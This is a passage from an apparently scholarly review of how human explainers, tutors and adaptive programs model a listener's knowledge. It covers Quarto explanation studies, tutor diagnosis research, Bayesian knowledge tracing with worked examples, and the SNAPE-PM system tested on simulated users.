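Schaffer and colleagues are inconsistent about how often explainers stopped although they knew about a gap. They write in the abstract that this happened often, but in the discussion that a few explainers did so and that many noticed the gaps only when they watched the video. The difference matters because an explainer who decides that a gap can wait has used a partner model, while one who discovers the gap on video had a wrong partner model during the explanation. Several explainers said they had been too busy explaining to attend to the listener's needs. The late discoveries also cast doubt on the other results, because explainers may have formed some of the beliefs they reported during video recall only when they watched the video.

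### The rules, and a test run

From these findings Schaffer and colleagues derive a set of rules for an explanation system that tracks a user's knowledge and interests on both sides of an artifact:

- **Start** with something in which the user has high interest and about which the user knows little.
- **Continue** while the user knows less than necessary or expresses interest.
- **Change perspective**, for instance from Architecture to Relevance, when the user's interest changes.
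- **Re-explain** when interest stays the same but knowledge no longer grows.
- **Stop** when the user expresses no further interest and knows enough.

Here is how they would apply if Mara were explaining Quarto to Ben, who has never played.

| What happens | What Mara believes about Ben | Rule and response |
|---|---|---|
| Ben sits down to learn the game. | He knows nothing about Quarto and wants the basics. | **Start.** She describes the board, the pieces and the winning line. |
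| Ben asks whether a diagonal line counts. | He has expressed an interest in Architecture. | **Continue.** She says it does, and adds that each player picks the other's piece. |
| Ben asks why he would give her a piece she could win with. | His interest has moved to Relevance. | **Change perspective.** She says he should avoid it, and that the skill lies in always having a harmless piece to give away. |
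| Ben says he will give her the pieces he needs least himself. | He has the same interest but has not understood. | **Re-explain.** She asks him to imagine three tall pieces in a line with a space at the end. Any tall piece would win her the game, so he must give her a short one. |
| Ben points out that a short piece would also win if all four were dark. He has no more questions. | He knows enough to play. | **Stop.** |

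The rules produce a sensible conversation, but Mara has to supply a lot that they leave out. When Ben talks about the pieces he needs, the rules for continuing and re-explaining both apply, because he knows too little and his interest has not changed. Neither rule identifies his mistake, which seems to be thinking that each player has their own set of pieces. Mara's example works only if it happens to correct this. A system would need a record of his likely error as well as an estimate of how much he knows.

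The rule for stopping is riskier. If Ben had only nodded when he heard that players pick each other's pieces, showing no interest in strategy, Mara might have taken the nod for understanding and stopped. Ben could then have lost within a few turns by giving her a winning piece. A designer could guard against this by having the system continue until Ben can avoid that mistake. But that requirement depends on his goal of being able to win, and the rules don't include goals. In the study, the researchers had given all the explainers the same goal. A system that followed the rules would stop too early for Kass and Finin's traveller, who asks only for a departure time.

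### Lasting and situational parts of a partner model

Other research on partner models makes a distinction that the rules lack. *The Symmetry of Partner Modelling* (Dillenbourg, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2016) argues that collaborators need some idea of what their partners know, want or intend at a given time. *Changes in Partner Models* (Buhl, Fisher and Rohlfing, 2024) summarises that work as dividing the partner model into a *dispositional* part, which covers long-term knowledge, skills and traits, and a *situational* part, which covers the knowledge, behaviour and intentions that are active in the present task and soon go out of date.

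Buhl and colleagues studied 59 explanations of the board game Quarto, which lasted five and a half minutes on average. Before and after each explanation, the explainer rated the listener on seven statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Ratings of how cooperative the listener was rose from 5.92 to 6.39, and ratings of how interesting the listener found the explanation rose from 4.86 to 5.27. Agreement that the listener "can contribute proficiently to explanations" rose from 5.46 to 6.14. Ratings of whether the listener liked games and played to beat others did not change reliably.

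The largest rise, from 3.38 to 4.34, was for the statement that the listener "is a real game expert". The listeners could not have become game experts in five minutes, so the explainers must have revised their estimate of something that had stayed the same. A system also has to be able to revise its first estimate of a user's expertise, even though that expertise hardly changes during use. However, the explainers may have mistaken a quick grasp of Quarto for wide experience with games. A system that records expertise and understanding separately in its user model is less likely to make this mistake.

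Buhl and colleagues also counted what listeners did. Those who asked questions came across as better able to contribute, and those who paraphrased the explainer or asked for reassurance came across as more interested in the explanation. These associations were mostly small, and the listener's behaviour was not measurably associated with ratings of motivation to play. In a poster about the study, Fisher (2024) notes that such a short conversation may give an explainer little chance to form more than a general impression.

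Schaffer and colleagues interviewed only the explainers, so they could not check whether the explainers were right about their listeners. Sangin, Nova and colleagues (2007) define the accuracy of a partner model as the difference between what A believes B knows and what B actually knows. Dillenbourg and colleagues compared accuracy within pairs and teams, and found in four of five experiments that when one partner had an accurate picture of the other, the other's picture tended to be accurate too. They take this as a sign that the quality of the interaction matters more than individual ability, although ability may also contribute. If they are right, the accuracy of an explanation system's user model depends on what the system gives users the opportunity to say, as well as on how well it draws inferences about them.

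### Does it help to follow the listener's interests?

Schaffer and colleagues planned to follow their interviews with experiments, and several have appeared. *Do Explainers Perceive the Explainees' Specific Interests and Knowledge?* reports an experiment with 65 participants in which the listeners were confederates, instructed by the researchers to show interest in either Architecture or Relevance. The explainers rated the listener's interests and knowledge for six moments on video. Their ratings differed depending on which interest the listener had shown, so explainers can notice an interest if the listener makes it obvious.

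Explainers respond only partly to the listener's interests. *Navigating the dual nature* (Terfloth, Buhl et al., 2026) used confederates in the same way in a Quarto experiment with 72 participants. Relevance made up 28% of the explanation when the listener showed interest in Architecture and 40% when the interest was in Relevance. Even a listener who kept asking about strategy received an explanation that was 60% Architecture. Explainers also rated the listener's interest in Architecture the same in both conditions, as if they took that interest for granted.

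A partner model is thus only one influence on what an explainer says. In *Between Function and Meaning*, a summary from TRR 318, the research centre behind these studies, Terfloth comments that explainers adapted when doing so fitted their own plan for the explanation. *Adding Why to What?* (2023), an earlier analysis by the same group, found a similar mixture. Of the 17 reasons explainers gave for turning from Architecture to Relevance, nine concerned the listener's needs and eight concerned what the explainer had intended to say anyway.

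The best evidence on whether listeners benefit comes from *Bridging the Dual Nature*. Terfloth and colleagues trained five student assistants to explain Quarto in three ways: emphasizing Architecture, emphasizing Relevance, or covering both about equally and explicitly linking them. A linked explanation might say that because the opponent picks the piece, a player must plan which pieces to give away. The 104 listeners then answered questions about the game and solved problems set in particular positions.

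The two one-sided explanations led to nearly identical results, although Architecture took up 72% of what explainers said in one and 26% in the other. Listeners who heard the linked explanation did no better than the others on the factual questions, but on the problems they did better than the other two groups taken together, by a little under half a standard deviation (p = .030). Length probably doesn't account for this, because the explanations that emphasised Relevance were the longest, at about eight and a half minutes, and their listeners had no such advantage.

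The result is fragile. The problem-solving test had only six items, which did not measure one ability very consistently, and a comparison of all three groups showed no significant difference (p = .087). The advantage of the linked explanation also loses significance (p = .111) when the analysis includes the two listeners whom Terfloth and colleagues excluded for failing an attention check.

The experiment is mildly discouraging for user models. The assistants followed their assigned emphasis whatever the listener was interested in, so the linked version was close to a good fixed explanation that the listener could ask questions about. It did at least as well as anything else in the study. Giving listeners mostly one side made no measurable difference to which facts they learned, which suggests that a system could misjudge a user's interest without doing much harm. However, the game may have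 been too easy to reveal any harm, since many listeners answered nearly everything correctly. Terfloth and colleagues also had to abandon separate scores for knowledge of Architecture and of Relevance, because the questions did not divide into those two groups statistically. Someone who understood the rules could perhaps work out much of the strategy. Architecture and Relevance are useful labels for what an explainer talks about, but there is little evidence yet that a user model should keep separate knowledge scores for them.

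### From a board game to an AI system

Schaffer and colleagues argue that an explainable AI system should have a component that does what a partner model does for people. They add that a system might do this better than people, because explaining would not distract it from the listener. The interviews show that people can describe a listener's knowledge, gaps and interests, and that they revise the description as the listener speaks. Nobody measured what the nine listeners had learned, so the interviews don't show that the description improved the explanation. The study also didn't test the proposed rules for starting and stopping.

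Quarto also differs from an AI system in being so small that an explainer has to cover nearly all of it, so the partner model mainly affects order and emphasis. A system that explains a medical prediction has to leave out most of its workings, and a wrong belief about the user could lead it to omit the one thing that user needed. Schaffer and colleagues expect partner models to matter more for complex digital artifacts for this reason, as users may care about only a few of the features. This is plausible, but nine explanations of a board game can't establish which facts about the user would be worth storing in those cases.

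Copying the explainers' habit of starting with Architecture could even be a mistake. The clinicians who used the cerebral palsy system, for example, were not mainly asking how it worked. Terfloth and colleagues warn that explanations written by engineers will probably also favour the mechanism. They tentatively suggest that a system should tell users what a decision means for them and what they can do about it before explaining how it reached the decision.

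Schaffer and colleagues intended to study digital artifacts next. The project's publication list, Paderborn University's *TRR 318; TP A04*, has 22 entries, but judging by their titles, none is a study of the partner models people form when they explain a digital artifact. Both 2026 experiments by Terfloth and colleagues still used Quarto.

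## How well tutors and tutoring programs judge what a learner knows

Schaffer and colleagues learned what explainers believed about their listeners but could not check whether those beliefs were true. Tutoring researchers can make this check by asking a tutor what a student knows, testing the student on the same points, and comparing the results. Some tutoring programs also keep a running estimate of each student's knowledge, and researchers have tested those estimates in much the same way.

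### Tutors who predicted their students' answers

*Can Tutors Diagnose Students' Understanding?* (Jeong, Siler and Chi, 1997) is an early comparison of what students knew with what their tutors thought they knew. Eleven undergraduates each tutored two eighth graders on the human circulatory system. Twice in each session, the student drew the path blood takes through the body and talked about it, while the tutor drew what they thought the student knew.

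Equipment failures left 15 usable pairs. The researchers compared the drawings and comments with a list of 38 correct facts. Students missed 46% of these facts, and tutors spotted 63% of the gaps. But tutors noticed only 7% of the false ideas that students expressed. The researchers also sorted the drawings into seven common mental models. Tutors were right about the student's model 82% of the time when it was the most accurate one, and 15% when it was any other. Jeong and colleagues concluded that the tutors had no detailed picture of the individual student and seemed to assume that students knew whatever they had heard. TAILOR and ILEX are built on the same assumption.

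In a longer 2004 article, Chi, Siler and Jeong similarly concluded that tutors judged fairly well what students had right but missed their false beliefs. In *Do Tutors' Content Knowledge and Beliefs About Learning Influence Their Assessment of Tutees' Understanding?* (2010), Herppich, Wittwer and colleagues repeated the method in Germany with 22 pairs, each made up of a university biology student as tutor and a learner about 12 years old. After the session, each learner answered 25 multiple-choice questions in which every wrong option represented a particular misconception. Learners could also tick "don't know". The tutors predicted each answer, and both tutors and learners made drawings, as in the American study.

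| | Learners' results | Tutors' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 49% | 58% |
| Wrong answers | 43% | 26% |
| Remainder, presumably "don't know" | 8% | 16% |
| Learners with a correct mental model | 36% | 82% |

The tutors overestimated how much the learners knew. They also misjudged what was wrong with the rest, expecting twice as many gaps as there were but only about 60% of the errors. On single questions, they predicted the learner's exact answer 43% of the time. If they had always predicted the correct answer to the question, they would have matched the learner's answer 49% of the time.

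Tutors who predicted more answers correctly had learners with better mental models at the end (r = .59, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Accurate estimates may help people learn, but learners' knowledge could also explain the tutors' accuracy, because a tutor who assumes too much will be more accurate about a learner who knows a lot.

Teaching experience did not keep tutors from overestimating what learners knew. *Does Teaching Experience Help?* (Herppich, Wittwer and colleagues, 2011) compared 21 biology teachers, who averaged 13 years of teaching, with 25 university students who also tutored. Coders scored the learners' drawings of blood circulation from 0 to 11, and scored the tutors' versions of those drawings the same way. Halfway through the session, the teachers overestimated the learners by 2.2 points and the student tutors by 1.0, though this difference between the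 groups could be due to chance. By the end, the teachers were 2.0 points too high and the student tutors 2.3. The student tutors' estimates had become less accurate, although tutors in general felt surer of their judgment at the end than in the middle. The comparison covered only the learners' overall picture of the circulation, so teachers may still be better at judging knowledge of single facts.

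The teachers' one clear advantage was that those who thought their estimates were accurate tended to be right, whereas the student tutors' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Rich's stereotypes stored a confidence rating with each entry, and such ratings are useful only if higher ratings go with more accurate entries, as the teachers' confidence did with their estimates.

### An hour with the same student

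Spending longer with a student helps tutors judge what the student knows, though less than one might expect. Siler and VanLehn (2003), in *Accuracy of Tutors' Assessments of their Students by Tutoring Context*, had 80 science and engineering students tutor others in physics, half of them face to face and half by typed messages. In each setting, 20 tutors kept the same student throughout. The other 20 switched students and, near the end, made predictions about a student they had not yet taught.

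Among pairs who communicated by typing, tutors' ratings of a student's competence correlated with the student's test score at .69 when the tutor knew the student and at .06, about what guessing would produce, when the tutor did not. Among pairs who talked face to face, the correlations were .27 and −.14, and the difference between them was not significant.

A tutor can rank students well and still overestimate all of them. Tutors who had taught a student expected too many right answers, and their predicted totals were no more accurate than those of tutors who had never taught the student. They were better at predicting which concepts the student knew, and an explainer mostly needs predictions of this kind. For example, whether to mention the 3% referral threshold in Joyce Acorn's case depends on whether this reader already knows it, and learning that the reader is above average does little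 to settle that.

The typed sessions are encouraging for systems that receive only text. Tutors who typed with their students judged them at least as well as tutors who talked with theirs, even though they could not see or hear the students and received less than a quarter as many words from them. Siler and VanLehn had pointed out that typing leaves a record to reread and gives tutors more time to think. The typed sessions also ran longer before the tutors made their predictions, 58 minutes compared with 41.

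### Why "Do you understand?" misleads

Tutors can ask students directly whether they understand. *Inferring What the Student Knows in One-to-One Tutoring* (Person, Graesser and colleagues, 1994) analysed 44 sessions in which graduate students tutored undergraduates in research methods. Checks such as "Do you understand?" or "Okay?" made up 35% of the tutors' questions. Students answered yes to 57% of these checks and no to 7%, and did not answer the rest.

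Person and colleagues compared these replies with the students' exam scores. Students who answered no more often tended to score higher (r = .42), while the share of yes answers had almost no relation to scores (r = .07). Saying no is awkward because it implies that the tutor explained badly. Many students may also have said yes sincerely, since it takes some knowledge of a subject to notice that you haven't understood it.

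Better students did not ask more questions overall, but a larger share of their questions were how, why or what-if questions. The best indicator of what students knew was how well they answered questions about the subject itself. Students who more often answered vaguely, wrongly or not at all tended to score lower on the exam (r = −.52).

The exam covered the whole course, and only a tenth of its questions were about material from the sessions. The correlations therefore show which replies come from strong students, but they are only indirect evidence of whether a student who says yes has followed the explanation just given. They do weaken the case for waiting until the user says "I don't understand", as Moore and Swartout wanted explainers to be ready to do, because such admissions were rare and came more often from the students who needed help least.

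### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Tutoring programs can avoid the question by watching students solve problems. Corbett and Anderson (1994), in *Knowledge tracing*, set out a method now known as *Bayesian knowledge tracing*, and a teaching guide, *KT Learning Lab 1*, calls it still the most widely used of its kind at scale. Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto (2000), in *Modeling Student Knowledge*, describe how it works in their tutors for algebra and the programming language Lisp. The developers break the subject into small rules, such as dividing both sides of aX = b by a to isolate X. Whenever a problem calls for a rule, the program notes whether the student got that step right, and updates the probability that the student knows the rule. The updates depend on four numbers for each rule:

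- **Prior (L₀):** the probability that the student knew the rule before the first attempt.
- **Learning (T):** the probability that a student who doesn't know the rule learns it at any one attempt.
- **Guess (G):** the probability that a student who doesn't know the rule gets the step right anyway.
- **Slip (S):** the probability that a student who knows the rule gets the step wrong.

If L is the current estimate, a right answer changes it by Bayes' rule to

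L′ = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

and a wrong answer changes it to

L′ = L·S / [L·S + (1 − L)(1 − G)].

The program then allows for the chance that the student has just learned the rule:

new L = L′ + (1 − L′)T.

For example, a rule might have a prior of 0.4, a slip rate of 0.1, a guess rate of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.15, and a student might get the first step right and the next one wrong.

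| Event | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.40 |
| Right answer | 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) | 0.75 |
| Learning step | 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15 | 0.79 |
| Wrong answer | 0.079 / (0.079 + 0.170) | 0.32 |
| Learning step | 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.15 | 0.42 |

The wrong second answer brings the estimate almost back to where it started. If that answer had also been right, the estimate would have reached 0.952, just above the 0.95 at which these tutors treat a rule as mastered.

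The method makes the strong assumptions that a student either knows a rule or doesn't, never forgets it, and is as likely to learn it from a wrong attempt as from a right one. It also treats each rule separately, so evidence about one doesn't change its estimate of the others. Programs that use it usually count only the first attempt at a step and treat a request for help as a wrong answer. They also cannot record false beliefs, which human tutors tend to overlook. A student who follows a wrong rule gets the same low estimate as one who follows none, and the tutoring programs that Corbett and colleagues describe generally made no attempt to diagnose misconceptions.

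In one test of the method, 25 students worked through five sections of the Lisp tutor until they had mastered every rule. The model predicted average scores of 94%, 89% and 86% on three tests, and the students averaged 88%, 81% and 81%. Its predictions for individual students were poor on the first test (r = .24), which most found easy, and good on the third (r = .66).

Of these students, 56% earned an A (at least 90% correct), compared with 24% of a group that did only the 38 required problems. Acting on the estimates seems to have helped, but the first group also did an average of 29 extra problems. A fairer comparison would have given everyone the same amount of practice and used the estimates only to choose which problems each student got.

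### Why the estimates drift

Like the human tutors, the program overestimated what students knew. Corbett and colleagues argued that some students had learned rules that worked only inside the tutor. For instance, the screen showed a tick beside each rule the student had mastered, so a student could get a step right by choosing an operation that had no tick yet. Forgetting could also lead to overestimates, because the model does not lower its estimates over time, even over a summer holiday. Corbett and colleagues rejected this explanation for the errors in their tests because the errors were no larger for material that students had met longer ago.

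The less students knew about the facts behind the rules, the more the model overestimated them (r = −.63). In a later experiment, 90% of students who received extra feedback about those facts earned an A on the relevant test, compared with 50% of those who used the ordinary tutor. Forgetting must still matter over longer gaps, and some later versions of knowledge tracing include it, according to *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a synthesis of research on tutoring by language models.

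A guess rate set too low also inflates the estimates, as with the four-option question about Joyce's percentages. Defining a skill too broadly can do the same. In one algebra lesson, students calculated how high a cannonball would be after a given time, often twice in the same problem. When Corbett and colleagues treated both calculations as one rule, they estimated a learning rate of 0.44. But errors rose at the start of each new problem and fell on the second calculation, because students could repeat what they had just done. When the calculations were treated separately, the estimated learning rate was 0.22 for the first and 0.94 for the second. With a rate of 0.44, a student who starts out not knowing the rule has an 82% chance of knowing it after three attempts, before the program takes any answers into account, compared with 53% for a rate of 0.22.

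Even with well-defined skills, two sets of parameters can fit a class's results equally well and imply different knowledge. The model's expected share of right answers at attempt n is

(1 − S) − (1 − L₀)(1 − S − G)(1 − T)ⁿ⁻¹.

*Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model* points out that this curve has only three free parameters, although the model has four. The prior and the guess rate affect the curve only through the product (1 − L₀)(1 − S − G), which in the example is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. A prior of 0.16 with a guess rate of 0.4 gives 0.84 × 0.5, which is also 0.42. Both versions predict that 48% of the class will get the first attempt right and 54% the second, but the share of students who knew the rule at the outset is 40% in the first version and only 16% in the second. After one right answer, the estimate for a student is 0.79 in the first version and about 0.4 in the second.

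*The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (Doroudi and Brunskill, 2017) showed that enough data can resolve this ambiguity. Beck and Chang had drawn attention to it in 2007 and called it an identifiability problem, meaning that no amount of data could settle which parameters are right. After a student gives one right answer, the first version above predicts a 75% chance of another and the second predicts a 60% chance. A developer with enough data can therefore tell the versions apart by fitting the model to each student's sequence of answers instead of to class averages.

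### Tracing knowledge in conversation

Many later methods replace the four parameters with neural networks. Researchers often compare methods by their AUC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Extended versions of Bayesian knowledge tracing still score close to the best models. *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery* reports AUCs for them within 0.04 of the best models on seven of eight datasets.

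All these methods need a series of answers marked right or wrong. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* points out that in a conversation, the evidence lies in what the student happens to say. Scarlatos, Baker and Lan (2024), in *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs*, made what they believe was the first attempt to trace knowledge in open tutoring dialogues. They used the language model GPT-4o to mark students' replies in mathematics tutoring transcripts as right or wrong and to name the skills involved, which let them train tracing models on the marks.

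Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues*, added an estimate of how hard each of the tutor's questions is. They prompt a small language model for a one-word verdict on the student, and take the difference between its scores for "GOOD" and "BAD" as the student's ability, θ. The difference between "HARD" and "EASY" gives the difficulty of the next question, d. The probability of a right reply is then

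1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − d))),

where training sets α, which controls how much the gap between ability and difficulty matters.

On dialogues with real students from the mathematics platform Eedi, the method predicted whether the next reply would be right with 64.3% accuracy and an AUC of 0.65. Methods that use only the sequence of skills and marks had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.56, so the wording of the conversation evidently helps prediction. The earlier method by Scarlatos and colleagues reached 64.2% accuracy without estimating difficulty, so estimating it added almost nothing. On a second set of dialogues, in which GPT-3.5 played the students, accuracy was 68.8% and the AUC was 0.77. Tests on simulated students may overstate how well a method works with real ones. A language model marked the replies in both datasets, so the accuracy figures measure agreement with its marking.

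Huang and colleagues count it as a strength that their ability estimates rise smoothly, because learning is gradual, but one of their own examples casts doubt on this. A student working with a bar diagram gave five replies, only one of them right, while the estimate climbed from 0.22 to 0.63. The student may have been learning from the tutor's hints. But the last reply was also wrong, and an estimate that rose whenever the tutor explained something would show the same pattern. Such an estimate would repeat the human tutors' mistake of counting what the student has heard as what the student knows. The method doesn't yet track misconceptions, which Huang and colleagues leave for future work.

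### When the user takes no test

A physician will not answer 25 multiple-choice questions before reading a cancer prediction. But Bayes' rule works with any sign from the user, not only test answers, provided the designer knows how often people who understand give that sign and how often people who don't understand do.

Some signs are nearly worthless as evidence of understanding. Suppose that 60% of people who understand say yes when asked if they do, and 55% of people who don't understand also say yes. These figures are invented, but they fit the near-zero correlation that Person and colleagues found. A yes then raises the estimated probability that someone understands from 0.40 to 0.42, whereas the right answer in the earlier example raised it to 0.75. A designer who wants to use smileys or silence as evidence needs to know how often each occurs among people who understand and among people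 who don't.

Users reveal more when they explain something in their own words. In the study by Jeong and colleagues, each tutor taught one student freely, then taught a second using only prompts that encouraged the student to explain and gave no information about the subject. Tutors noticed 13% of the false ideas when prompting and none when teaching freely. They credited 65% of students with the most accurate mental model when prompting and all of them when teaching freely. These figures come from samples of ten and five pairs, and the prompting always came second, after the tutors had some practice. Prompting seems to do little harm to learning, since Chi, Siler and colleagues found in *Learning from human tutoring* that students learned as much when tutors prompted them as when tutors explained.

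A system can also check the user's understanding as part of their task. It might ask the physician whether she would refer the patient and why, which would show what she understood from the figures without feeling like an exam.

In any check, the right reading and the likely wrong one must lead to different answers. Suppose a system is checking whether a reader takes the percentages in Joyce's explanation for shares of her risk. Asking what her risk would be without the difficulty swallowing is useless, because both readings give 31.9 − 30.8 = 1.1%. A much better question is what her risk would be if she had no difficulty swallowing and were also 40. A reader who takes the figures for shares will subtract another 28.7 and get a risk below zero, while one who understands them will reply that the list doesn't give the answer.

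## A program that tracks its listener while explaining a board game

SNAPE-PM is a program that explains the board game Quarto in short written messages. After each message, it uses the user's smileys, typed questions or silence to revise its estimates of what the user has understood and how well the user is following. Amelie Robrecht, Christoph Kowalski and Stefan Kopp of Bielefeld University described the design and tested it on simulated users in *SNAPE-PM*. In a second article, *Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (Robrecht-Hilbig, Kowalski and Kopp, 2026), they tested it on 199 people to find out whether a user model should include more than what the user knows.

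### Facts and estimates

The program stores the game as a *knowledge graph*, a network of short facts that each link two things, such as "Quarto is a board game". The graph groups the facts by topic, lists which facts a user should know before hearing a given one, and rates each fact's complexity from 1 to 3. This information is the same for every user. The user model includes an overlay that gives each fact a number, the user's *level of understanding*, instead of one of two marks. The number rises when the user reacts positively to a message containing the fact and falls when the user reacts negatively.

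The other part of the user model consists of four estimates about the user as a whole.

| Estimate | What it means | Evidence | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Familiarity with board games in general | Positive feedback | Choosing between plain wording and comparisons with other games |
| Cognitive load | How much working memory is in use | Typing speed and deletions, and the estimate of expertise | Deciding how much to put in one message |
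| Attentiveness | Whether the user is present and taking in the messages | Positive and negative feedback | Deciding whether an example or comparison is worth the risk |
| Cooperativeness | Willingness to take an active part | Typed questions, and the estimate of attentiveness | Interpreting silence |

The last two, attentiveness and cooperativeness, come from a theory by the linguist Jens Allwood and his colleagues, which orders feedback into levels. A listener has to be in contact with the speaker, then perceive the words, then understand them, before they can accept or reject what the speaker says. Evidence about one level is therefore also evidence about others. Someone who asks a sensible question must have read the message, so signs of cooperativeness are also signs of attentiveness. A low estimate of attentiveness also lowers the estimate of cooperativeness, because someone who has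 stopped reading can't have understood.

The model has no entries for goals or interests, and the program assumes that everyone wants to learn the whole game. Like other overlays, its record of what the user knows cannot represent false beliefs, such as the idea that each player owns a set of pieces.

### From smileys to probabilities

Users can click a happy or unhappy smiley, or type a question into a text box. The explanation pauses when they click into the box, and a language model identifies which fact the question is about. The program also treats a lack of response as evidence.

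A *dynamic Bayesian network* turns these signs into the four estimates. It stores the probabilities that each feature is low, medium or high, and uses the result of one step as the starting point for the next. Knowledge tracing does something similar with right and wrong answers, but in this network the features also influence one another.

*SNAPE-PM* does not list the probabilities in the network, but made-up ones can show how silence changes the estimate of a user's expertise. Suppose that users with high expertise click the happy smiley after 40% of messages and users with low expertise after 20%, and that both are equally likely at first. One click raises the probability of high expertise from 0.50 to 0.67. One message without a click lowers it only to 0.43, but five such messages lower it to 0.19, even though the user may simply have been reading.

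The designers had some reason to treat positive feedback as a sign of expertise. In an earlier study, people who rated their own expertise more highly gave more positive feedback. Negative feedback was unrelated to expertise, so the program ignores it when estimating expertise.

Cognitive load was harder to measure. Researchers can estimate it from speech, for instance from the number of words or the variety of vocabulary, but typing hides most of these signs. People who type delete words instead of repeating them and pause where a speaker would stumble. The program therefore compares the time per character and the number of deletions with the same user's average. If both are above average, it takes this as a sign of higher load, and if both are below, of lower load. It treats mixed results as no evidence. Comparing users with themselves is sensible because a slow typist is not necessarily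 overloaded, but the measure works only when someone types.

### Choosing the next message

To pick a message, the program sets up a *Markov decision process*, a standard description of a series of decisions that specifies the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to a given new situation, and a reward. The probabilities depend on the user, whereas in a textbook case they stay fixed during planning, so the program builds a new decision process after every update. It then simulates many possible continuations, using a method called Monte Carlo tree search, and chooses the message that did best. To keep this fast enough for a conversation, it plans only one block of facts at a time.

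The program can introduce a new fact, deepen one it has already mentioned, or answer a question. A new fact can take the form of a plain statement (your opponent picks your next piece) or a comparison (unlike in chess, your opponent picks your next piece). With E for the current estimate of expertise, between 0 and 1, and c for the fact's complexity, the program predicts these levels of understanding:

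plain statement: (1 + 0.5E/c) / 2

comparison: (1 + E²/c) / 2

For a fact of complexity 1, this gives:

| Expertise | Plain statement | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

Plain statements are the better choice below an expertise of 0.5, and comparisons are better above it. Complexity doesn't change this threshold because it divides both bonuses equally. Giving an expert a plain statement can lose up to 0.25, while giving a novice a comparison never loses more than about 0.03. The designers say they use two forms because comparisons with unfamiliar games confuse novices, but their formulas barely penalize that confusion.

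Another assumption is that one mention always brings the predicted level to at least 0.5, even for a complete beginner and the hardest fact. TAILOR and ILEX used a stronger version of this assumption. Unlike them, SNAPE-PM can lower the level again after negative feedback.

When the listener has not understood a fact, the program can rephrase it, give an example, add a detail or compare it with another game. Each of these closes half of the remaining gap in understanding and adds a bonus. The bonus is 0.5E/c for a rephrasing or an example and E²/c for a detail or a comparison, so the second bonus is again larger when E is above 0.5. As published, these formulas can produce levels of understanding above 1. For example, an added detail would take an expert with E = 0.8 from 0.70 to 1.49 on a simple fact, so the program presumably caps the result.

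The probability that a message gets through depends on the reader's attentiveness, A. It is (1 + A)/2 for a rephrasing or an added detail, but only A for an example or a comparison, which require more of the reader. If A is 0.4, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4. Oddly, this means an example is never a better choice than a rephrasing. The gain is the same, but the example is more likely to fail unless attentiveness is perfect, in which case the two are equal. The program still used some examples in simulation, perhaps because its search relies on random trials and doesn't always find the best option.

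Cognitive load, L, limits how much new material goes into one message. The capacity is

(1 − L) × 5,

so an estimated load of 0.6 leaves room for a total complexity of 2. The program could then combine two simple, connected facts (Quarto has strategy, and the strategy is complex) or state a single fact of complexity 2. Load also affects the reply to a yes-or-no question. Below 0.5 the program prefers a bare "Yes", and above it a restatement such as "Indeed, a game for two."

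The rewards determine the order of the facts. The reward for introducing a fact is the user's average level of understanding of its prerequisites, minus 1. If the user has understood two prerequisites to levels of 0.9 and 0.7, the reward is −0.2, whereas levels of 0.3 and 0.1 would make it −0.8. The program therefore tends to explain a fact's prerequisites before the fact itself. The reward for deepening a fact is −1 minus the fact's distance in the graph from the previous topic, which discourages jumps between distant topics.

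Cooperativeness should matter when a user stays silent, because someone who usually asks questions when confused has probably understood if they say nothing. *SNAPE-PM* describes this effect in words, but its formulas for choosing a message don't include cooperativeness. The designers chose the constants 0.5 and 5.

### How the first version handled silence

The program grew out of a simpler one that Robrecht and Kopp tested on simulated users in *SNAPE* (2023). The earlier program updated its estimates only at the end of each block. It estimated attentiveness by averaging the old value with the share of messages that had received any feedback. If a user started at 0.9 and responded to four messages in ten, the estimate would fall to 0.65 after one block and to about 0.53 after the next.

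Robrecht and Kopp deliberately gave this program some wrong starting profiles. For instance, they told it to expect an attentive expert, then gave it the feedback of a distracted novice. The program made most of the correction within the first three or four blocks. By the end, its estimates depended on the feedback and hardly at all on the starting profile. This suggests that designers can start from a stereotype, provided that users give enough feedback to correct it.

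Two of their sample conversations, about Quarto's board, show how much the profile matters before then. The program took one simulated user, Hermione, for an attentive expert. When she didn't react to being told that unused pieces lie beside the board, it repeated the point, again got no reaction, and moved on as if she had understood. It took another, Harry, for a distracted novice. When he didn't react to being told that the board consists of fields, it added that there are 16 of them, and when he still didn't react, it compared the layout to a net. The block took four messages for Hermione and eight for Harry, who was also told that the board is made of wood. The program thus treated Hermione's silence as understanding and Harry's as a reason to go on explaining. Either interpretation may be right, but silence alone isn't enough to determine which.

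### Simulated users and the case of Luna

For SNAPE-PM, the team simulated 140 conversations with each of five users. Four of them gave feedback at constant rates.

| User | Messages that got feedback | Share of feedback that was positive | Average estimate of expertise | Steps in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermione | 90% | 90% | 0.79 | 135 |
| Ron | 40% | 80% | 0.61 | 173 |
| Harry | 60% | 30% | 0.47 | 375 |
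| Neville | 80% | 30% | 0.47 | 482 |

The program mostly introduced new facts to Hermione and Ron, and spent more time with Harry and Neville deepening facts it had already introduced. It used more comparisons than plain statements with all four, including the two whose average expertise was below the switching point of 0.5. Its estimates of those two listeners' expertise varied a good deal during a conversation, so they were often above 0.5, and below that point the formulas give plain statements only a tiny advantage.

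The simulated user Ron represents a keen chess player who rarely bothers to respond. His silence lowered the program's estimate of his expertise, sometimes to below 0.5. The simulations provide no information about cognitive load, because the team gave every simulated user the same typing behaviour.

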